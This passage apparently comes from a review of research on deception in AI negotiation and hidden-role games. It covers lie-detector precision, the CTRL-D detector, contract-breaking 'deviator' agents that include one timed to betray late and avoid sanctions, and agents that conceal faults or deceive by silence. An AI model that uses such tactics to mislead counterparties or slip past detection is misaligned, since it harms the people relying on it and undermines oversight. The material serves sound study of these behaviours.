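Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a share $b$ of all messages are lies, and a detector catches a share $r$ of the lies but also flags a share $f$ of the truthful messages. Its precision is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The table shows what happens to a detector that catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truthful messages.

| Lies per 1,000 messages | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision |
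|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the items are deceptive, as in the first row. The rate of deception in the second row is close to the rate at which people marked their own lies in the twelve games of *It Takes Two to Lie*, and the third row matches the rate between people in the 24 games. The detector is equally good in every row, but about nine in ten of its alarms are false in the last row.

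Suppose that all the messages in the second row are offers like Austria's. With the invented figures used earlier, Turkey's chance of winning is 18% if it accepts an honest offer, 14% if it refuses and 9% if it accepts a false one. Refusing an honest offer therefore lowers Turkey's chance by 4 percentage points compared with accepting it, and refusing a false one raises it by 5. If Turkey refused every flagged offer, it would lose a total of 380 points on the 95 false alarms and gain only 150 on the 30 correct ones. Turkey would do better to ignore the detector unless its precision rose above 4/9, or 44%. This calculation leaves out the harm to alliances when honest players find that nobody believes them.

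However, lies may be much more common among offers that leave the recipient vulnerable than across all Diplomacy messages, many of which are small talk. The overall rate of lying may therefore be the wrong starting point for judging such offers.

### Wording before a betrayal

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), which predates language models that could negotiate, studied 249 online games of Diplomacy with 145,000 messages. It counted a betrayal when two players had supported each other over at least three seasons (there are two in each game year) and their friendship then ended in at least two hostile acts. It matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar point in the game, that never ended that way. It analyzed only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still helping.

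Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships. In one exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign, and Austria replied "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and immediately invaded German territory. The researchers speculate that the extra warmth was overcompensation. Future betrayers also talked less about future plans than their victims did, which makes sense because a player who knows that an alliance is about to end has little reason to discuss next year.

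The cues were weak predictors. A classifier that used them to predict whether a friendship would end in betrayal was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. A second classifier was applied only to friendships that ended in betrayal, to identify the season just before the break. These seasons made up 14% of the total. The classifier's F1 score was 0.31, where F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25.

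Politeness was particularly hard to use as a cue because its link to betrayal can reverse depending on how close the betrayal is. Over the whole friendship, betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims, though this difference could have been due to chance. But they became less polite as the attack approached.

The study included only betrayals in which the victim was still helping shortly beforehand, which left out anyone who saw the attack coming and stopped helping. The victims in the data had therefore failed by definition, so the claim that the classifier outperformed them is less impressive.

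Deception also leaves traces in language models' wording, but these are just as hard to interpret. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by twelve models. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves who know one another, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers did.

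Wolves also seemed to use more emotional language only because of a single Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Human raters, who judged whole statements, found that wolves defended themselves at greater length and made more effort to look trustworthy.

Five language models tried to tell from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. Half the speakers were wolves, and the models were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time. If only one speaker in twenty were lying, a judge that correctly identified 70% of liars and 70% of honest speakers would be right about only 11% of the speakers it called liars.

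Nobody had checked whether the statements were true, and wolves can state facts while villagers can be wrong, so the judges were also not detecting lies as such. In another of Cui and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier distinguished ordinary villagers from players with special roles on the same side with 89.8% accuracy. These two groups have no conflict of interest, so much of what a classifier learns from wording may be about a speaker's role in the game rather than honesty.

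### Bait, switch and edge

The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues presented in *Should I Trust You?* looks at interests as well as wording. They call it CTRL-D, and designed it to find offers that are "too good to be true". The detector works in five steps:

1. A parser turns the message into proposed moves. Here, Turkey would attack Rumania and Austria would support the attack.
2. Cicero's strategic software suggests what each player might do instead. Turkey might keep its army in Bulgaria, and Austria might attack Bulgaria.
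3. Cicero's value function estimates how well each player would do under different combinations of these moves.
4. The software calculates three differences between the estimates, called bait, switch and edge.
5. A small neural network takes these three numbers, along with a numerical representation of the message's wording, and decides whether the message is a lie.

$V$ is the value function's estimate for the recipient, and $W$ is its estimate for the sender. The brackets show whether the recipient accepts the offer and whether the sender keeps the promise.

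Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting the offer if the sender is honest:

$$\text{bait} = V(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - V(\text{refuse}, \text{keep})$$

Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender then breaks the promise:

$$\text{switch} = V(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - V(\text{accept}, \text{break})$$

Edge is what a dishonest sender gains if the recipient takes the offer instead of following its own plan:

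$$\text{edge} = W(\text{accept}, \text{break}) - W(\text{refuse}, \text{break})$$

The table gives invented estimates of each player's chance of winning, in percent.

| Turkey's move | Austria's move | Turkey's chance | Austria's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Rumania | Support Turkey | 18 | 16 |
| Attack Rumania | Attack Bulgaria | 9 | 21 |
| Stay in Bulgaria | Support Turkey | 14 | 15 |
| Stay in Bulgaria | Attack Bulgaria | 14 | 15 |

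The bait is 18 − 14 = 4 points, so Turkey has a reason to accept. The switch is 18 − 9 = 9 points, so Turkey has a lot to lose if the promise is false. The edge is 21 − 15 = 6 points, so Austria would profit from deceiving Turkey.

But the three numbers would be the same if Austria meant to keep its word, because they measure only how tempting a double-cross would be. A high bait value is a weak warning by itself, because every good offer has one. The numbers also leave out what Austria would later lose if Turkey stopped trusting it. The network therefore has to learn from examples which combinations of numbers and wording tend to accompany lies.

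### What the detector caught and missed

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on messages that players in *It Takes Two to Lie* had marked as true or false, then tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, for a precision of 0.950. It missed the other 61 lies, so its recall was only 0.238. Because it flagged so few messages, the precision is uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 76% to 99%. Even the low end of that range is far above the precision people achieved.

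The one false alarm shows the limits of judging an offer by the interests of whoever makes it. Germany told Russia that it wouldn't interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet on defense. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking this promise, but kept it.

For comparison, the researchers gave a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the message, the board position and the orders that Cicero's software expected from the sender, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive. The model flagged 455 of the 1,000 messages, and 412 of those were truthful. It caught 43 or 44 lies, but flagging 455 messages at random would have caught about 36. It often treated any difference between a proposal and the expected orders as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy player usually has many reasonable moves. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by 2026 standards, so this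 result is weak evidence of what current models could do with the same information.

The parser found no proposed move in 41 of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, so CTRL-D had nothing to calculate. None of those 41 contained the keywords that mark a lie about moves. They included excuses, false claims of friendship and evasive answers. The researchers corrected the parser's errors in the other 20 by hand, which raised recall to 0.300, or 24 lies out of 80. CTRL-D still missed about 15 of these 20, even with a correct description of the offer.

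It is also unclear how much bait, switch and edge contributed to the result, because Wongkamjan and colleagues did not report testing the same network without them.

CTRL-D did less well on a larger collection of 40,000 games that Meta supplied. Players in these games hadn't marked their lies, so human reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing what senders had promised with what they ordered. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, with a precision of 0.727. A stricter Llama prompt, which compared promises with expected orders one by one, flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282.

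For every 1,000 messages, these rates imply about 10 correct flags and 4 false alarms from CTRL-D, compared with 19 and 47 from Llama. CTRL-D is the better choice for someone who will refuse every flagged offer, but Llama might be better for someone who only wants a reminder to look twice. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted their detector to give that kind of reminder and said their goal was to maximize recall, but CTRL-D flags few messages and misses most lies. The reviewers' method also counts an honest change of plan as deception, so the true precision for lies may be lower for both detectors.

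### What the sender did before

In Diplomacy, long-standing allies betray each other less often than newer ones, but the risk remains substantial. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* found that 35% of friendships that had lasted two seasons ended in betrayal, compared with 23% of those with ten or more seasons of mutual help.

Records of a party's actions can be more useful when it has to keep working against the others. In the repeated scored negotiations, for example, agents usually identified the saboteur from its votes. Records of conversation seem to help much less.

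In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) tested whether earlier messages help a model detect deception. They used 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon played by people. In Avalon, a minority of players are secretly "evil" and try to sabotage the group's quests. Both sides have reasons to lie, and 18% of the messages were deceptive. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of 37.8% when it judged each message by itself, and 69.5% when it also saw all the earlier messages from the game.

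That improvement is smaller than it looks, because calling every message truthful would have been right 82% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of truths that a detector gets right, rose only from 0.520 to 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. Together, the two measures imply that Gemini went from catching about 74% of lies to about 26%, while the share of truthful messages it recognized rose from about 30% to 79%. With the history, the model labeled fewer messages as lies but did not get much better at telling lies from truths. The task is hard for people too, and Clay and colleagues say they struggled to label the messages themselves.

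Newer models do much better at a different task, identifying the evil players by the end of the game. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the record of quests, votes and discussion from 25 five-player games of Avalon. Each model took the position of a good player and had to name the two evil players among the other four. Random guessing would succeed one time in six, or in about four of the 25 games.

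| Detector | Games with both evil players identified, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on similar games | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

Evil players are easier to detect than lies for several reasons. Evidence builds up over the game, the number of evil players is known, and half of the candidates are evil, so false alarms are a much smaller problem. Some evidence can also be used without judging anyone's honesty. For example, if a good player goes on a quest with one other person and the quest fails, the other person must be evil.

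The games were also artificial. Software fixed the outcomes, teams and votes in advance, and language models then wrote matching dialogue in which each speaker followed an assigned tactic and some liars were deliberately clumsy. Training on these games did not carry over well to real ones. On the same 20 human games that Clay and colleagues used, the trained Qwen model that had tied for first place identified both evil players in only 35% of games, while an untrained version with a different prompt did so in 40%. Both figures are well above the 10% expected from guessing two of the five candidates, but 20 games are too few to say which version was better.

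### Do language models deceive better than they detect?

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf in which every speaker privately labeled its own statements as honest or deceptive and the other players judged them. Werewolves won 70 of the games and villagers won 10. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time.

That precision is only slightly higher than a player would have achieved by calling every statement a lie, because speakers had labeled 69.4% of all statements deceptive. The true and false judgements listed in the study imply slightly different rates from the ones it reports, but the advantage is small either way.

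The labels are also doubtful. Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly as many as the werewolves' 76%, apparently because they counted hedging and caution as deception. The rules of a game can also favor one side regardless of how well the players lie, so the werewolves' success doesn't show that they lied well.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) compared AI players with people more directly, using GPT-4-Turbo to try to identify the mafia members from transcripts of Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf. The detector was less accurate on 35 games among GPT-4o agents than on 28 games among people. Kao concludes that the models deceive more effectively than people. However, copies of one model may write so similarly that there were fewer differences to detect, regardless of how well they lied.

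AI agents may also be hard to catch because they seldom say anything plainly false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examined 1,100 simulated games of Among Us, another game with hidden saboteurs, and found that agents running on Llama 3.2 deceived mostly by being vague. They did this more often under pressure, but it rarely helped them win. A vague statement contains no proposed move, so a detector like CTRL-D would have nothing to calculate.

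Deception by silence is even harder to detect. In the sales negotiations of *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model playing the seller hid a known transmission fault when revealing it would have threatened the sale. A monitor flagged between 83 and 179 instances of deception per 100 negotiations, depending on the models involved. One negotiation can contain several instances, so these figures are not the percentage of negotiations in which sellers deceived. The counts may also include false alarms.

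Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested eight recent models in a game where four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms have food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone knows. The models played both the informed and uninformed roles. The informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of 392 games, under a broad definition that includes keeping quiet. It usually proposed the death room to another agent or said nothing while one headed there. Only one game was classified as involving false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge.

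When the informed agent gave an honest warning, the others often doubted it. Agents that voiced doubt entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. Claude Opus 5 deceived in every game in which it was the informed agent, and it doubted 84% of the honest warnings it received. The agents' doubts weren't unreasonable, though, since they had no reason to think that any player could know where the death room was.

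Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and in GPT-5.6 Sol it dropped from 90% of games to none. Agents also believed the warnings. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which anyone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%.

The transcripts suggest that agents in this version pressed one another to say who had the information. Informed agents then found it harder to stay silent, and most told the truth. But agents also lied more often, making false statements in 42 games instead of one. In 39 of those games, the informed agent denied knowing anything when another agent asked.

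## Protecting agreements against parties who break them

Detectors miss most lies in Diplomacy, so parties also need resistance, which is the ability to decide well even when a lie goes undetected. Resistance differs from general suspicion, which means doubting every offer and losing good deals as well as bad ones.

Suppose Austria again offers to support Turkey's attack on Rumania, and Turkey can't tell whether the offer is honest. Besides accepting or refusing, Turkey may be able to make a smaller attack that keeps more units near Bulgaria. The table gives invented figures for Turkey's chance of winning, in percent.

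| Turkey's choice | Austria keeps its promise | Austria attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 18 | 9 |
| Cautious attack | 16 | 13 |
| Refuse the offer | 14 | 14 |

If Turkey thinks the offer is as likely to be false as honest, the cautious attack is worth 14.5 points on average, compared with 14 for refusing and 13.5 for the full attack. The cautious attack is the best choice whenever the probability that Austria is honest is between one third and two thirds, so in that range Turkey doesn't have to find out whether Austria is lying. But if 95% of such offers are honest, the full attack is worth 17.55, and a player who always refuses gives up an average of more than three and a half points per offer to avoid an occasional loss.

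Training can help a model resist pressure from the other side. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language-model buyer that learned to haggle through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behavior that earns rewards. Against a seller who begged for a higher price, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Against an insulting seller, the figures were 0.50 and 0.13. A buyer that holds out for a good price doesn't need to judge whether the seller's desperation is real. Diplomacy players can't rely on firmness alone, though, because they need allies to make progress.

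### How the Diplomacy agents signed contracts

Kramár and colleagues studied what happens to such alliances when some agents can break their agreements. The agents agreed on contracts through one of two protocols, and each contract restricted both parties' orders for the next turn only.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace. Neither party may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help any unit do so. Without the ban on helping, Austria could keep its army out of Bulgaria, as agreed, but use it to support a fleet that attacks Bulgaria. An agent proposes peace if it estimates from simulations that it is more likely to win with the contract than without it. The contract takes effect if both parties propose it.

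Under the Propose-Choose protocol, an agent can offer each of the other players a contract that specifies every order the two of them will give. Each agent then picks one contract from those it has made or received, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one. Austria's offer to Turkey therefore competes with the other players' offers.

To decide what to offer, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that favors deals from which both sides gain. If a contract gives parties $i$ and $j$ winning chances of $d_i$ and $d_j$, and they would have $b_i$ and $b_j$ without a deal between them, the rule picks the contract with the highest value of

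$$(d_i - b_i)(d_j - b_j)$$

among those that leave neither party worse off. Suppose Austria's chance without a deal is 15%, and there are three possible contracts.

| Contract | Austria's chance | Turkey's chance | Product if Turkey has 14 without a deal | Product if Turkey has 16.5 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 18 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| B | 17 | 17 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
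| C | 20 | 14.5 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | Turkey would lose |

Austria would normally offer contract B, but if Italy offers Turkey a deal worth 16.5, Austria has to offer contract A, which is better for Turkey. The agents can't check every contract, so they sample promising orders for both sides. They also simulate the deals other pairs might make and use the results to update each party's alternative.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Both kinds of agent chose moves in the same way, so the advantage came from the contracts. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate. These figures measure what negotiators gain at the silent agents' expense, because Diplomacy has only one outright winner and seven equally good negotiators would still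 win a seventh of the games each.

### What happened when contracts stopped binding

Kramár and colleagues then added agents, called deviators, that could sign a contract and break it. A simple deviator signs contracts as an honest agent would but then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it if the best orders it can find that break the contract look better than the best that keep it. For example, suppose Turkey has committed to attacking Rumania, and Austria's chance of winning is 16% if it helps as agreed and 21% if it takes Bulgaria instead. A conditional deviator playing Austria would take Bulgaria.

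Even simple deviators won significantly more often than agents that always kept their contracts, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often. Detection would have helped little before the first breach, because both kinds of deviator negotiate exactly as honest agents do and choose their orders only after signing, so there is no plan to detect before then. A warning based on bait, switch and edge could only show that breaking the contract would be tempting.

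### Refusing contact and striking back

The researchers tested two defenses, both of which begin only after a partner breaks a contract. Until then, the defending agents deal with everyone normally and keep the benefits of cooperation, which they would lose if they were suspicious of everyone.

Some defenders simply refuse any further contracts with the offender for the rest of the game. Others, called sanctioning agents, also try to make the offender lose. A sanctioning agent $i$ picks the move with the highest value of

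$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning after the move, $V_j$ is the offender's, and $\alpha$ sets how much it cares about hurting the offender. Suppose Austria has broken a contract with Turkey, and Turkey has two possible moves.

| Turkey's move | Turkey's chance | Austria's chance | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand elsewhere | 15 | 20 | 15 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
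| Attack Austria | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 − 12 = 1 |

Turkey ignores the breach and expands when $\alpha = 0$, but at $\alpha = 1$, the value used in the experiments, it attacks Austria even though this lowers its own chance of winning. The two moves score equally at $\alpha = 0.25$, so Turkey attacks at any higher value.

Agents that refused contact with conditional deviators either beat them or greatly reduced their advantage, depending on how many of each were playing. Sanctions worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. This defense depends on the numbers because a lone sanctioning agent has too many deviators to punish.

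### A deviator that learned to wait

Conditional deviators are easy to punish because they break a contract for even a slight gain, often early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which keeps every contract until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are weak enough that their retaliation would do little harm. From then on, it acts like a conditional deviator. The researchers tested many combinations of thresholds for gain and weakness against six sanctioning agents and kept the best.

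Under Mutual Proposal, the best version of the learned deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts and won 1.7% more often, in relative terms, than a sanctioning agent. If every game has one winner, it won about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent won about 14.3%. Under Propose-Choose, it kept 99.7% of its contracts and won 1.0% more often. These gains may be slightly inflated, since the researchers selected the best of many settings and chance can shift such small differences.

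When the learned deviator broke a contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. This fits the discount-factor condition for loyalty, since an agent has less to lose from a ruined alliance late in the game. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but it did so when it was already in a good position, so the breach alone doesn't explain that win rate.

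The 99.8% figure shows that sanctions made communication mostly truthful, but the learned deviator may still be an unsafe ally. An agent can sign as many as six peace contracts every turn, so it could maintain a high rate of honesty by keeping hundreds of unimportant ones and still make its partner lose by breaking the one that decides the game.

### Who pays for the punishment?

In the example above, Turkey gives up 2 points to take 8 from Austria. The chances of all seven players add up to 100, so the other five each benefit, gaining 10 points between them without doing anything. Turkey would therefore be better off if another player punished Austria. Punishing also requires a player to give up more points as more players break their contracts.

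A population of sanctioning agents is therefore not fully stable if its members can learn. Some may stop punishing because they win fewer games when they punish, and once enough have stopped, breaking contracts becomes advantageous again. Some may also start breaking contracts late in the game, as the learned deviator did. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and found that the population was close to, but not at, an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

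Permanent sanctions are also harsh on honest mistakes. In this study, the contracts specify which orders are allowed, the game reveals every order, and the agents don't mistype. But language-model players often fail to write the order they promised. If an honest ally gets 2% of its promised orders wrong, the chance of at least one error in 50 agreements is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Under these rules, that single error would bring sanctions for the rest of the game. A more forgiving rule would avoid this, but a deviator could use the same leniency to break a contract without being punished.

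### Binding contracts and mediators

A binding contract needs no punishment for violations because the parties cannot break it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared binding contracts with several other ways to support cooperation. It used six language models and four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate.

The contracts attach payments to actions rather than forbidding them, and the software enforces the payments. In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players could sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. Each player would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperating would always be the better choice.

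Under mediation, players can let a third party act for them according to a rule published in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate for everyone if all the players delegate, but defect for those who delegated if any player does not. The models themselves proposed the contracts or mediators and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common in the population.

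| Arrangement | Average payoff | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, with a record of their past actions | 32 | – |
| New partners, with records of their past partners too | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Payment contract | 80 | 100 |

Contracts did best at first, partly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to a good mediator. Reputation did surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and longer records reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, although their result for the simpler record uses a weaker definition of rational play. But under each arrangement it is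 also rational to defect if everyone else will, so none of them guarantees that the parties will cooperate.

Binding contracts require someone who can observe what each party did and penalize those who broke the terms. They also don't protect a party from signing a bad contract. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Contracts can also help parties cooperate against outsiders. If the company and the ministry could bind themselves to the riverside site with no compensation, the residents could no longer win the ministry over with a better offer.

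### Greedy parties and saboteurs

Some parties do damage without breaking any promise. In 2023, Abdelnabi and colleagues studied two kinds of these parties in a scored negotiation game played by GPT-4 agents. GPT-4 is now an old model, but later work built on their setup.

A greedy party still aimed for a deal but was told to get as much as possible for itself. A saboteur was told to wreck the talks, or to take as much as it could if a deal seemed likely. Its prompt suggested pushing for deals that one party would oppose but others might support. In some games the saboteur chose which party to target, and in others the researchers chose. The other agents were not told about these instructions.

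| Variant | Games ending in a successful deal (%) |
|---|---|
| Everyone willing to compromise | 81 |
| One greedy party that wanted limits on the project | 57 |
| Greedy project proposer | 27 |
| Two greedy parties that stood to benefit from the project | 65 |
| Saboteur that chose its own victim | 63 |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58 |

With about 20 games per variant, the differences among the middle results could easily be due to chance. The greedy proposer clearly did more harm, which makes sense because that party named the final deal. Part of the saboteur's apparent effect comes from the scoring. A deal could normally pass with one of the six parties against it, but with a saboteur present it needed the support of all five others.

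The other agents sometimes made concessions to a greedy party, and some final deals rewarded it at their expense. Detecting lies wouldn't have helped them, since a greedy party can be honest about wanting more. Saboteurs that chose their own victims were often too obvious, and the other agents tended to ignore them and follow the majority. But when a saboteur was assigned a victim and happened to share the preferences of the proposer and the funder, the three formed a powerful coalition, and the victim's score in the final deal fell.

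Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a moderator could detect and penalize such agents. They also point out that a greedy proposer might fool a moderator by appearing willing to compromise.

### Letting a deal pass over one veto

A voting rule can stop a saboteur from blocking a deal, even if nobody knows which party is the saboteur. In the repeated negotiations studied by Sarker and colleagues, a deal needed four of five votes, so no single party could block it. This protection works only if there is just one saboteur and the honest parties agree with one another.

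In the games with trust scores, agents accepted between 48% and 60% of the proposals that honest parties made. A proposal passes if at most one of the four voters rejects it, so when the saboteur rejects an honest party's proposal, the other three voters must all accept. If each honest voter accepts with probability one half, independently of the others, this happens with probability $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%. If the fourth voter were honest too, the proposal would pass with probability 31%.

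The real results were similar. Of the honest proposals that would have satisfied every honest party, only 7.8% to 32.5% passed, depending on the model and the conditions. Some voters also misunderstood the effect of their vote. One agent rejected a deal in the last round because it expected the saboteur to reject it too, which it thought would mean "failure regardless of my vote", although its own vote could have saved the deal. Guidance on using trust scores helped some models avoid this mistake, but the rule alone did not.

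Requiring only three votes would make a deal harder to block, raising the chance of agreement in this example from 12.5% to 50%. But it would also let three parties impose a deal on the other two, much as the company and the ministry could outvote the residents. A saboteur that wants to isolate a victim could then use its own vote to help pass a harmful deal.

### When software alters the messages

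An honest agent can also do harm if something changes its message on the way. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested this with seven language models playing a stag hunt, a game about whether to rely on others. Each player chooses Stag, a joint project, or Hare, a safe alternative. In the main setting, which had five players, choosing Stag earned 4 if at least three players chose it and nothing otherwise. Choosing Hare always earned 2.

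The players spoke in turn, and each announced its choice with a short reason. For some players, the software secretly reversed the choice and wrote a new reason to match. The other players saw only the reversed choice, which also determined the payoffs.

| Players with reversed choices | Success by original choices (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97 | 97 |
| Four of five | 78 | 12 |

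Most of the fall in coordination comes directly from the software altering messages, rather than from the players becoming worse at coordinating. If all five players choose Stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one Stag choice remains, and the project fails however well everyone judged the situation.

The 78% figure also doesn't show that honest players resisted well. With four reversed players, the honest player earned an average of 1.44 per round, when it could have earned 2 by always choosing Hare. With three reversed players, honest players earned 1.70. They kept relying on a project that usually failed, though games lasted at most four rounds, which gave them little time to learn this.

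The game carried out the reversed choices, so each altered report was accurate about what its sender would do. The last player to speak could have counted the earlier reports and known whether choosing Stag would succeed. Liu and colleagues note that discounting reports by the rate of corruption isn't necessarily the best strategy. They also say that testing the effect of misleading messages alone would require altering the messages while carrying out the original choices.

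### Checking promises

The same experiment shows how verification can fail. Comparing the reports with the actions would not have revealed the error, because they matched every time. The affected agents' reports differed from their original choices, which only each agent's operator could see. Verification works only if the parties can check the relevant fact in time.

In Diplomacy, players see each other's orders only after committing their own. They can then sanction a player who broke an agreement, but it is too late to save a territory, such as Bulgaria, that was lost as a result. Other claims can't be checked even afterwards. In a scored negotiation, for example, the residents never see the company's private points, so they can't check its claim that medium compensation is its limit.

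Parties can sometimes protect themselves by splitting a deal into steps. A buyer might pay for each delivery before ordering the next, so that a dishonest supplier can cheat only once and for a small amount. This works badly if the last delivery is the most valuable, because the supplier then has no future orders to lose by cheating.

### A pause before accepting

Wongkamjan and colleagues propose a milder remedy, which they call friction. When a detector flags an offer, it prompts the recipient to stop and question the offer before acting. Turkey could use the pause to ask Austria for details, ask Italy what it has heard, or look for a more cautious attack.

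A party loses less by pausing to ask questions than by refusing an offer, so pausing can be worthwhile even when most warnings are false. In the earlier example, Turkey should refuse flagged offers only if more than 44% of them are lies. Suppose that pausing loses Turkey the equivalent of half a point, and that questioning exposes half of the lies, each of which would have lost it 5 points. Pausing then prevents an average loss of 2.5 points per false offer, so it is worthwhile if more than 20% of flagged offers are lies. A detector with a precision of 24% would therefore justify questioning flagged offers but not refusing them.

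The remedy works only if players have time to ask questions, the answers are informative and warnings are rare enough to take seriously. The language model that flagged almost half of all messages in the researchers' test would have interrupted players so often that they might soon have ignored it. The researchers' own detector flagged far fewer messages but missed most lies. The study measured the detector's accuracy, not whether its warnings improved players' decisions. An honest ally may also resent being questioned, particularly if it happens every turn.

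## What deception in a game shows about conduct outside it

A language model that breaks its promises in Diplomacy might also break them when it negotiates with suppliers for a company. The argument for this worry runs as follows:

1. The system makes false promises in a game.
2. The game's rules don't fully explain why.
3. Some real negotiations reward false promises in a similar way.
4. So the system may make false promises there too.

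The conclusion is modest, because "may" is compatible with a very low rate. The argument doesn't support treating a model's betrayal rate in a game as a measure of its character.

### When the rules allow lying

Diplomacy players know before they start that nobody has to keep their word. A promise in the game is arguably closer to a poker bluff than to a signed order, so calling it a false promise may be misleading.

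This objection is hard to answer for the game in *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026). Four players collect sets of animal cards, and one can challenge another for an animal by offering money cards face down. Some money cards are worth nothing and exist only for bluffing, so an offer of three cards might be worth 150 coins or none. The opponent must either accept without looking at the cards or make a counter-offer.

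A language model that bluffs in this game is playing it as designed, and so is EconomyAgent, a simple program that Müller and Müller wrote for comparison. EconomyAgent bluffs when it estimates that the opponent is unlikely to counter, which is no reason to expect it to lie to customers.

Diplomacy permits lying but doesn't require it, and models that play under the same rules behave differently. In Duffy and colleagues' games, Kimi-K2 broke its defensive promises far more often than Gemini-2.5-Flash did. The rules can't explain that gap, but it may come from how well each model judged its position rather than how willing it was to deceive.

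### Roles and prompts

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, borrow the term "magic circle" from the study of games, where it means a space in which the rules of play replace ordinary social obligations. They argue that models recognize games and behave in ways that don't carry over to other settings. A model playing France in Diplomacy may break its word because players of France tend to do so.

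However, models also play roles outside games. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. During talks that led to an actual day with a colleague's dog, one agent blamed its slow reply on a busy spell after moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person online, much as Cicero may have done with its excuse about a phone call.

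Another employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it had up to $100 for a bike, then pleaded that it "ain't got much" and got the price down from $75 to $65. Probably nobody was fooled, but the same plea from a less comical agent might have been believed. A party that relies on an agent's false statement loses just as much if the agent was only playing a role.

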